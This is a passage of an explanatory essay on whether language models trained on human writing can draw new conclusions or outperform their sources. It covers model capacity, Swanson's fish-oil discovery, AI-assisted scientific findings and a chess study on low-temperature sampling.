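# Could an AI trained on everything humans have written act on its own and go beyond it?

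## The question, and what a language model keeps of the written record

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers set a language model's parameters by showing it text and correcting its predictions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many agents, which are systems that choose actions towards a goal over many steps and adjust those actions based on the results. The raw material for training is the written record, meaning all surviving human writing that a machine can read, including code and mathematics.

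How far can training on that record carry a system? One argument holds that such a system could apply logic to the record, extend its patterns and act on its own. It runs in four steps:

1. The record holds facts about the world and worked examples of reasoning, such as proofs, experiment reports, measurement tables and repair logs.
2. A system can predict this text well only if it learns some of the facts and some of the reasoning.
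3. What the system learns applies to cases that no author wrote about.
4. People can make a system with these abilities act, by giving it a goal and connecting its output to tools.

Few people dispute that the written record contains reasoning as well as facts. The claims about prediction and new cases are harder to establish, since a model might lower its prediction error mostly by learning habits of style, or might reason well only on familiar problems.

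The opposing argument is that a model trained on text lacks three things a capable agent needs. It has no body, so it has never seen, touched or moved the things its words refer to. It has no feedback, because it learns from texts that people have already finished, not from the results of its own attempts. It has no context, because much of what a person must know to act well in a particular place is never written down.

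In *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accepts much of the objection about the body. He writes that most human experience is not based on language, and that text alone gives an impoverished view of the world. He answers that the models learn from far more language than a person does. A child hears perhaps 10 million words a year, while OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from about 500 billion, or as many as 5,000 children hear in their first ten years. This quantity explains why text has taken the models further than many researchers expected, but it does not settle whether words alone can ever connect to things, which is the problem of grounding.

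### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about the dangers of AI, gives an example of a single training step. A medical report describes a patient who became confused and began to shake on the third day in hospital, and continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The model gives 70 per cent probability to "elevated", 20 per cent to "normal" and 10 per cent to everything else. The next word in the report is "normal". The training procedure then shifts every parameter very slightly in the direction that makes "normal" more probable.

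The size of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. In the example it is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.3 bits; had the report continued with "elevated", it would have been 0.5 bits. The average over a text of *N* tokens is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *x_t* is the actual token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. A model that gave 100,000 possible tokens equal probability would have a loss of 16.6 bits.

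Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, since the doctor who wrote the report only had to copy down a laboratory result that the model had to infer. But the average loss doesn't show how much of this inference the model does. Grammar, set phrases and repetition make up a large part of any text, and a model can get better at predicting all of them without getting better at predicting ammonia levels. A low loss is therefore weak evidence of medical understanding, which has to be tested directly.

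### Pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning

The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, consists of this kind of prediction and produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of further questions. Developers use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent.

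The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a full training sequence in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its researchers pretrained the larger of two models, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. From this base model they made specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. Each specialist first learned from high-quality examples in its field, then went through reinforcement learning. In this stage the specialist produced its own answers, reward models scored them against criteria for the field, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, the researchers trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do.

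The balance between the stages has changed over a few years. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make a model follow instructions, and ChatGPT brought the method to the public in November 2022. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to reason at length before answering improved its results in mathematics and coding. By mid-2026, evaluators judged new flagship models mainly on long tasks for agents.

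In pretraining, a model is corrected against text that someone else wrote, while in reinforcement learning it is corrected by the results of its own attempts. Critics find this second kind of feedback missing from text. A system trained in both ways can therefore surpass its human sources without showing that the texts alone were enough.

### Why a model is not a library

A model does not contain the texts it learned from, because it is too small to hold them. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) puts the average token at 4 bytes of plain text. At that rate, a training set of 15 trillion tokens, a common size in recent years, is 60 terabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at the usual 16 bits each, is a file of 140 gigabytes. The text is about 430 times larger than the file.

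The usable capacity is smaller still. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it by training small models on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no pattern, so any success in predicting them must come from memory. They enlarged the training set until the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can store roughly 30 gigabytes.

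That is a long extrapolation, because the models in the random-token experiment had at most 20 million parameters. Other experiments also give lower values. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the smallest model that could recall them all. Counting all parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits at their larger dataset sizes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits from an experiment with random labels.

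| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model | Text for each unit of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 7 GB | 8,700 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.04–2.19 | 18–19 GB | 3,200 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 31.5 GB | 1,900 |
| Whole file at 16 bits | 16 | 140 GB | 430 |

The comparison overstates the gap in one respect, since ordinary text is repetitive and compresses well. But if a good compressor reduced the 60 terabytes to a tenth, the result would still be about 190 times the model's capacity at 3.6 bits a parameter. Morris and colleagues give around 7 terabytes for 15 trillion tokens, which is hard to reconcile with 4 bytes a token, but even that is more than 200 times the capacity. At the same rates, even a larger model, the big DeepSeek-V4, could hold only 720 gigabytes of the 132 terabytes in its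 training set, or about one part in 180.

The model must therefore discard most of the detail, and training favours whatever lowers the loss most for the space it occupies. A rule lowers the loss more for its size than a list of answers does. For example, a table of the million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, at 11 bits each, would take more than a megabyte. A procedure for addition fits in a few lines of code and also works for numbers outside the table.

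Experiments on real text fit this account. When Morris and colleagues replaced the random tokens with web pages, their models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. As the researchers added more text, the models remembered particular passages less well and predicted unseen text better. With a large enough training set, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages outside it, so the successful completions came from general patterns. But the researchers had removed duplicates before training. When a text appears many times on the web, models do sometimes reproduce it word for word.

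Basareh and colleagues tested the advantage of patterns directly. In some of their datasets, certain facts followed from others. For example, if *a* is a sibling of *b*, then *b* is a sibling of *a*, and if *a* is the mother of *b* and *b* is a parent of *c*, then *a* is the grandmother of *c*. Learning these datasets took a smaller model than learning random facts. This difference disappeared when the researchers tuned the training less thoroughly, which suggests that a model does not always find the patterns in its data.

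Rare facts have no such shortcut. The year an obscure institution opened can't be derived, so a model has to store it, which takes about 9 bits if there are 500 possible years. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested a large set of models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but newer models of a given size did no better than older ones. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. The paper is a preprint by one author at a company, and its estimates of model size have a threefold margin of error in either direction, but its finding about rare facts agrees with the capacity measurements.

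Training tends to drop facts such as a neglected observation in a little-read paper, which is a problem for anyone who hopes a model will notice what specialists have missed. A model can recover such an observation if the paper is included in its input. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens of input, about 4 megabytes of text, but someone or something must first select the right text.

### How much human text there is

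The most recent broad estimate is the 2024 revision by Villalobos and colleagues. They estimated that the web pages indexed by search engines contain 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion, and that the whole web contains 3,100 trillion. After allowing for quality and for repeated passes over the same text, they put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens, which they expected developers to use up between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), a study of training on the same text several times, still cites the estimate.

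DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens equal 11 per cent of the effective stock. They may be a much larger share of the distinct text worth using. Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on without a significant loss of performance. That would leave 51 to 204 trillion tokens of the indexed web, and 33 trillion is between about a sixth and two thirds of that. Both calculations assume that DeepSeek used only human text from the public web.

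The web is also becoming a less reliable source of human writing, so a model trained on new web text now learns partly from the output of earlier models. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) applied a detection program to about 490,000 English-language pages collected since 2021. The Next Web (2026) reported that roughly 10 per cent of pages in a random sample from July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship, as did over a third of those published since ChatGPT appeared. Detectors misclassify individual pages, so these figures are more reliable for the collection as a whole than for any single page.

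### Systems that learn from more than text

By 2026 the leading systems no longer learn from writing alone. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, with images included from the start, and then trained by reinforcement learning in large numbers of automatically built tasks and environments. Qwen3-VL, one of two models examined in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), learned from captions, documents, code and video before its own reinforcement learning. Other systems also take in sound.

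Success by a system of this kind is weak evidence of what text alone can do, because the pictures or the practice may have made the difference. Better evidence comes from narrower systems whose training material researchers controlled, such as a chess model trained only on the moves of recorded games, or a model trained only on text written up to a chosen year. For learning how much a missing body, feedback or context matters, useful cases isolate one of them and compare systems with and without it.

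### Three senses of improving on the record

Disagreement about whether a model can go beyond human writing often depends on what "beyond" means. In the most modest sense, the model draws a new conclusion from information already in print. Suppose one paper reports that a substance lowers some quantity in the blood, another reports that the same quantity is too high in patients with a certain disease, and no one has read both. A model trained on both papers could infer that the substance might help those patients. To show that a model has done this, we would have to show that the connection was absent from its training data and that it holds up when someone tests it.

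Performing better than the people who wrote the training text is a different achievement, and it has to be measured by a score, such as games won, diagnoses confirmed or programs that run. It doesn't require new ideas. A model that combines many people's judgements can cancel out their separate mistakes, and may outperform every one of them using only methods they all knew. *If Anyone Builds It* goes further, arguing that training strengthens whatever works, whether or not a human ever thought that way, so human text sets no fundamental limit. The same page leaves open whether language models will learn enough in this way to automate science.

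In the most demanding sense, going beyond the record means producing ideas that the record does not imply. If everything chemists have published on a question is compatible with several theories, inference from the publications cannot pick the right one, and someone has to run an experiment. In practice, it is hard to tell which ideas the record implies. A discovery often looks implied once it has been made, and in mathematics every theorem follows from axioms that are already in print, even when the proof depends on a concept that no mathematician had thought of before.

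## Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome: new conclusions from published papers

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes contract so strongly that the skin turns white and numb. In 1986 Don Swanson, a professor at the University of Chicago's Graduate Library School, suggested fish oil as a treatment. He was not a physician, and he drew the idea from published medical papers without doing any experiments. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump together. Another group reported that Raynaud's patients tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump too readily. Together, these findings implied that fish oil might help the patients, an idea nobody had published before.

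The researchers in the two fields did not read each other's work. Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on similar blood changes and Raynaud's, and found no trail of citations from one group to the other, so a Raynaud's specialist who followed up every reference would not have reached the fish-oil papers. Swanson's linking of the two groups is a clear example of going beyond the record in the most modest sense. He did it himself with a library index, so it shows what the record contains but not whether a language model can find it.

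### The A-B-C method

Swanson's reasoning has a simple form. A is a substance, C is a disease, and B is a bodily change that appears in the papers on both. In the form that Swanson and later researchers gave the method, it has five steps:

1. Choose a disease, C, and collect the papers on it.
2. List the bodily changes, B, that these papers report in patients. For Raynaud's, the list includes high blood viscosity and high platelet aggregation.
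3. Search the rest of the literature for substances, A, that push those changes the other way. Fish oil lowers both.
4. Check that the papers on A and C do not cite each other, and that no one has already proposed the link.
5. Write out the argument with its evidence, so that specialists can criticise it and test it.

The premises do not prove the conclusion. Pneumonia raises body temperature and paracetamol lowers it, but paracetamol does not cure pneumonia, because the fever is an effect of the infection. Similarly, viscous blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks. The hypothesis is more plausible when several independent B's support it, although each of them could still be a side effect of the disease.

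Swanson relied more on this kind of accumulation in 1988, when he linked magnesium to migraine. He started with no substance in mind and looked for substances connected to the bodily changes described in the migraine literature. He found eleven separate connections to magnesium. For example, some papers reported that low magnesium helps waves of suppressed electrical activity spread across the brain, and others implicated such waves in migraine. Two placebo-controlled trials published in 1996 tested whether magnesium prevents attacks. One found a clear reduction and the other found no benefit.

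### Popper and undiscovered public knowledge

Swanson called such unnoticed links "undiscovered public knowledge" and based the idea on Karl Popper's philosophy. Popper distinguished physical objects (World 1) and mental states (World 2) from the contents of theories, problems and arguments (World 3), which he called objective knowledge. People create World 3, but it has properties they did not put there. Popper's example was the whole numbers. People invented counting, but no one decided which numbers would be prime, so mathematicians had to discover the facts about primes.

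Tuđman's *Popperova epistemologija i informacijska znanost* examines attempts to base the whole of information science on Popper's claim that knowledge can exist independently of people. Many philosophers reject that claim because they think knowledge needs someone who knows it. Swanson's argument relies only on the weaker claim that published statements have logical consequences whether or not anyone has worked them out.

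He also borrowed Popper's view that we can criticise and improve a theory but never finally verify it, and applied it to searching. A librarian can improve a search but can never show that it has found everything relevant to a problem, so some related papers will stay unconnected however good the index is. *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) traced who had cited this work and found that it had attracted significant attention in library and information science.

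### The fish-oil trial

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah, at Albany Medical College, ran a controlled trial of fish oil in Raynaud's patients. They presented their results in 1988 and published them in full as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking which. They then cooled the patients' hands and timed how long an attack took to begin.

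In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 46 after six weeks. The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. Five of the 11 primary patients on fish oil had no attack at a later visit under conditions that had caused one before, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

Swanson reported the trial as support for his main point, that separate but logically related literatures can be a source of new knowledge. The trial does support this, but it had so few patients that a handful of different responses would have changed the result. It also tested only the link from A to C. Its published rationale included, among other effects, a helpful response of the blood vessels to poor blood supply, so the improvement does not show that viscosity and platelets were the reason. Fish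 oil did not become a standard treatment for Raynaud's. Doctors usually prescribe nifedipine, a drug that widens blood vessels.

### More links than anyone can test

The case proves that the record implies things that no one has read out of it. It doesn't show how to tell the valuable implications from the worthless ones, and the number of candidates grows much faster than the record. With *n* topics there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so twice as many topics give about four times as many pairs. Suppose that an excellent filter rejects 999 of every 1,000 pairs, and that the world can afford 100 clinical trials a year for the rest:

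| Topics | Possible pairs | Pairs left after filtering | Time to test them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 5 | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 500 | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 50,000 | 500 years |

At 32 patients per trial, the trials in the last row would need 1.6 million volunteers. Each further topic would add 10,000 pairs, ten of which would pass the filter. Swanson avoided the problem by choosing a disease and judging which connections looked medically sensible. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that listed the terms two literatures had in common, but a person still had to decide which terms were meaningful.

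### Why had language models made so few connections?

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, about connections of this kind. In the interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel said that language models had memorised almost all human knowledge without making one new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice two causes of the same symptom and see a cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought the models already had enough knowledge, particularly in biology, but not yet the skill to put the facts together.

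*Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated the puzzle eighteen months later and reported that Patel had still received no good answers. In 2023 the blogger had replied that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but by 2025 he was less sure. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, also accepted Patel's premise. He thought the models were mostly filling in gaps between things people already knew, whereas a breakthrough requires someone to ask a new question.

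Part of the puzzle arises because "memorised" overstates what models retain. They lose most of the rare details in their training text, and Swanson's method depends on such details. A model may have learned a great deal about fish oil in general but kept nothing from the particular articles that mattered.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), offered two other explanations. Developers freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so it cannot learn from its own work. Gwern knew of no one with comparable amnesia who had produced a major new idea. Models also think only when someone gives them a task. People's minds keep working in the background, and someone in the shower may have an idea about something they had not considered for years.

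Gwern proposed a "day-dreaming loop" to supply the missing activity. A program would pick two items at random from a store of facts, and a model would look for an unobvious connection between them. A second model would score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program would add the best ideas to the store, where they could be combined with others. Almost all pairs would produce nothing useful, so the search would be expensive. Gwern guessed that it might multiply the cost of using a model by up to 20, and perhaps by 100 for a good solution. Few customers would pay that much for an occasional insight.

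Whether that is practical depends on what goes into the store. If a model spent 2,000 tokens on each of the 50 million pairs in the table's last row, it would produce 100 billion tokens, or 0.3 per cent of the number in DeepSeek-V4's training set. But Swanson joined particular findings, and there are far more findings than topics. A million findings make 500 billion pairs, which at the same rate would take 1,000 trillion tokens, about 30 times that training set. The critic is a bigger weakness in the proposal than the number of tokens. It could reject nonsense, but it could not have determined from the text of Swanson's argument whether fish oil would work in patients.

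Results since then contradict the claim that models discover nothing. The evaluation group METR, in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), collected public counts of discoveries up to August 2026. Discoveries of software security flaws rose most sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed nine flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, and credited 15 of the 36 to AI or to people at AI security firms. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from six to 39, with at least 18 found by AI. Discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated too. Seven measures of progress in algorithms, such as the strength of a chess program, showed no clear acceleration. METR used agents to collect and analyse the data, and warned that mistakes probably remained.

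These discoveries count against the idea that a model must daydream to find anything new. Anthropic's engineers gave one model a short prompt that essentially asked it to find security flaws in a program, and it found some. The prompt specified what to look for, and running the program could show whether a flaw was real. METR notes that checking an answer is usually easy where a single number can measure progress. But checking a medical connection takes months and a group of patients. Patel's question has therefore narrowed. Models do make discoveries, but there is much less evidence of the kind he described, in which a model pieces together an overlooked cure from separate papers.

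### Google's AI co-scientist and a question about bacteria

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a well-known test of whether a language model can combine published findings. It is a group of agents running on the Gemini 2.0 model. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise the proposals. The system ranks the hypotheses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons, then refines the best. This resembles Gwern's generator and critic, except that a scientist supplies the question.

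José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question whose answer they had found in the laboratory but not yet published. The question concerned stretches of DNA that live in bacteria and spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Most phages can infect only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the researchers had found the same stretches of DNA in very different species. Their experiments showed that this DNA directs the making of its own heads, which then join to tails from various phages, and each kind of tail gives access to different bacteria.

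After two days the system returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked highest matched the unpublished result. Penadés had spent about a decade on the problem. He was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

The magazine New Scientist then pointed out that much of the answer was already in print. In 2023 the Imperial group had published a paper on how this family of DNA elements takes phage tails to spread, and the system had that paper among its materials. The paper lacked one step, because the researchers then believed that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also use tails floating outside the cell. The system may just have overlooked the assumption that had held the scientists back. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately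 and that the system had put them together.

This criticism refutes the claim that the system had an idea wholly absent from the record, but not the claim that it drew an unstated conclusion from published papers, as Swanson did. The co-scientist's task was easier than Swanson's, though. He had to find two literatures that no one had connected, while the Imperial group gave the system a well-chosen question and one of the group's own papers, which contained most of the answer. One success on one question is also weak evidence of how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

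### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed a discovery in data that no one had fully examined. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Conventional software sorts such data by features that researchers specify in advance, so it can miss oddities no one thought to specify. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model would detect them.

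About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they gathered more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to about 20 for closer study. One agent found a row of repeated DNA sequences beside an enzyme gene in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. A second gene, for a protein of unknown function, lay nearby. The researchers named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

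The arrangement looks somewhat like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. There is little evidence that it could be used that way. According to Perfil, the repeats produced many small RNA molecules in a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria, and did so again when Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli*. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes outside biologists who considered the finding interesting but early and incremental.

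Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, sets out his case. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised filed a patent covering them and others in 2023. His group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for writing and coding for about three years. Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes with Claude, and the group had shared its analysis of the same 2022 data, which had helped the group identify the repeats more than a year earlier. He suspects that Anthropic trained later models on this material, though he accepts that the match could be a coincidence.

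Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, but claimed credit for noticing the repeats beside it. No one has established that Mestre's work reached the model.

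The evidence favours Mestre's claim to have made the finding first. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that many people in the field knew about these systems. But a finding can be new to the published record even if a few specialists already know it, and a model that reached it without their help would still have made the same discovery.

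It is much harder to settle whether Claude had that help. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show the model examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats, and that they found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This supports Anthropic's account of how the agent spotted the pattern, but something in training may still have made the agent more inclined to look there, and Anthropic has not published the exact prompts. Outsiders could test Mestre's suspicion by questioning the same model about these phages with its databases and web access switched off. If it described the repeats in detail, leakage would be the most likely explanation. If it could not, leakage would be less likely but still possible, because a text can influence a model that cannot recite it.

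## A chess model that played better than the games it learned from

Chess is a clear test of whether a model can outperform the people who wrote its training text. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on the written moves of games between weak players. Two of the three models they compared played much better than any player in the training games.

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website that gives each player a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. From about a billion games played in 2023, the researchers made three training sets, leaving out players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They trained a model with 50 million parameters on each set.

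Each game was a line of text that listed the moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and ended with the result. The model learned to predict the next character. No one gave it the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. It had to work out from the list of moves where every piece stood, like someone playing blindfold.

The researchers rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable difficulty. They first used several hundred games against Maia, a family of programs that imitate human players on Lichess, to estimate the Lichess ratings of three Stockfish levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each model then played 100 games against each level. It could write anything, including illegal moves and nonsense, and it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

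When the researchers removed almost all randomness from the models' choice of moves, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The model with the 1000 ceiling reached closer to 1450, about 450 points above its ceiling. By the standard formula for chess ratings, a player with that lead should score 93 per cent against the lower-rated player. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass its data.

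These ratings come from games against programs, and the models might have done somewhat worse against people. But the uncertainty in Stockfish's ratings was only 45 to 59 points, too little to explain a gap of 450. Maia had shown the same effect earlier. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that each version plays above the level of its training games, and compares Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players. According to *maia chess*, the project's code page, the developers run Maia without the search through future moves that most chess programs use, so search cannot explain the extra strength.

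### Temperature

The setting that controls the randomness is called temperature. To write text, a language model has to pick one of the tokens to which it has given probabilities. If *p_i* is the probability of option *i*, a temperature of τ changes it to:

$$p_i(\tau)=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1 the model picks options in proportion to their original probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likelier options, and near zero the model almost always takes the likeliest. For three moves with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the formula gives:

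| Temperature | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the model at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. Its parameters, and so everything it had learned about chess, were the same at every temperature, but it played better than its training games only at low ones.

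To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the 1000-ceiling model had played at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to evaluate them all. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions, some with gains of more than 5 points. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing sensibly for a while and then making one terrible move. The model sometimes reproduces such a move at a temperature of 1 but rarely does near zero.

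Low temperatures also helped several ordinary language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, so the benefit isn't limited to chess. But a model can improve its score this way without outperforming the people it learned from.

### Why the top choice can win when the average cannot

Zhang and colleagues also proved when this kind of improvement is possible. They imagined *k* experts who answer the same questions equally often, and a model that learns their answers perfectly. For a question *x*, the model's probability for an answer *y* is then the average of the experts' probabilities:

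$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Proposition 1 states that a model sampling from this average can never beat the best expert. Sampling from the average is the same as choosing an expert at random for each question and giving that expert's answer. The expected score *R* is therefore the average of the experts' scores, and an average can't be higher than its largest member:

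$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\le \max_i R(f_i)$$

According to Proposition 2, a model that always gives its most probable answer beats the best expert if and only if it also does so when sampled at every temperature below some positive value. Lowering the temperature works like a vote in which the most popular answer wins.

Suppose three players face a position with one best move. They find it 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time, and they spread their mistakes evenly over ten other moves. On average, they play the best move 50 per cent of the time and each wrong move 5 per cent of the time. A model that samples from this average finds the best move less often than the strongest player does, but a model that always picks the most probable move finds it every time.

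The right move can be the most popular one even if most players don't know it. Proposition 4 covers experts who each know one area and guess at random elsewhere. If there are 30 legal moves, and one player in ten knows the right one while the other nine guess, the right move gets 13 per cent of the probability and every other move gets 3 per cent. Proposition 3 shows that even a single expert is enough if the expert's mistakes are random.

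Real chess differs from this example in two ways. After about 15 moves most positions are unique, so the training data has no record of what people played in them, and the model has to estimate what players of this standard would do from similar games. The model also writes each move character by character. If three knight moves have probabilities of 20 per cent each and a pawn move has 40 per cent, the most likely first character is N for knight, at 60 per cent, and the model misses the pawn move even though it is the most likely single move. These differences help to explain why the improvement was much smaller than in the example. At near-zero temperature the 1000-ceiling model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent at a temperature of 1.

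### When everyone makes the same mistake

The vote fails if the players tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the next position contains an undefended pawn that is a trap, because a player who takes it will lose a piece. The three players see the trap 30, 35 and 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise they usually take the pawn.

| | Scattered mistakes: plays the best move | Trap: plays the best move | Trap: takes the pawn |
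|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Player B | 50% | 35% | 55% |
| Player C | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Model sampling from the average | 50% | 35% | 55% |
| Model taking the top move | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The model now takes the pawn every time, and does worse than the weakest player. Adding more games by players with the same habit would make that choice more certain. If a fraction *s* of all positions are traps, the model finds the best move in a fraction 1 − *s* of positions, and Player C finds it in 0.6 − 0.2*s*. The model therefore does better than Player C when fewer than half the positions are traps.

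This limit applies to all imitation of human writing. If nearly every medical writer of a period recommends bleeding for fevers, a model that gives the most common answer will recommend it too, and more consistently than the writers did. Something other than the writers' agreement has to expose the error. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, the results of its games exposed its errors.

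Shared mistakes may also explain why the 1500-ceiling model failed to improve on its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes such slips. To test this, they measured how varied the moves were in each training set, on a scale from 0 (everyone plays the same move) to 1 (players choose equally among all the legal moves). They sampled a million games from each set and used the roughly 3,000 positions with more than 100 recorded moves. The average variety fell as the rating ceiling rose.

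That result is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it. The measure covers few positions from the middle of the game, and it can't distinguish players who agree on a good move from players who agree on a bad one. All three models also had 50 million parameters, and if that is too few to play blindfold chess much above 1500, the results would look the same. A stronger test would hold the experts' skill constant and vary only how much their mistakes differ.

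### Denoising, selection and generalization

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran such a test in an invented world where they could control what each simulated expert knew. They built the world from a network of real facts in Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that no model could already know the answers. The simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained language models on those paragraphs. They distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources.

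Skill denoising is the effect seen in the chess model, where independent errors cancel out. The researchers gave each expert correct knowledge of a fixed share of the facts and made up independent errors for the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly when it gave its top answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. With fewer experts, the errors were less varied and accuracy was lower.

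Skill selection means learning each subject from the people who know it. The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and had the experts write more often about the areas they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was almost perfect even when each of them knew just 1 per cent of the facts, and it improved as they kept more closely to their own subjects. For two experts, *a* and *b*, the model can beat both only if:

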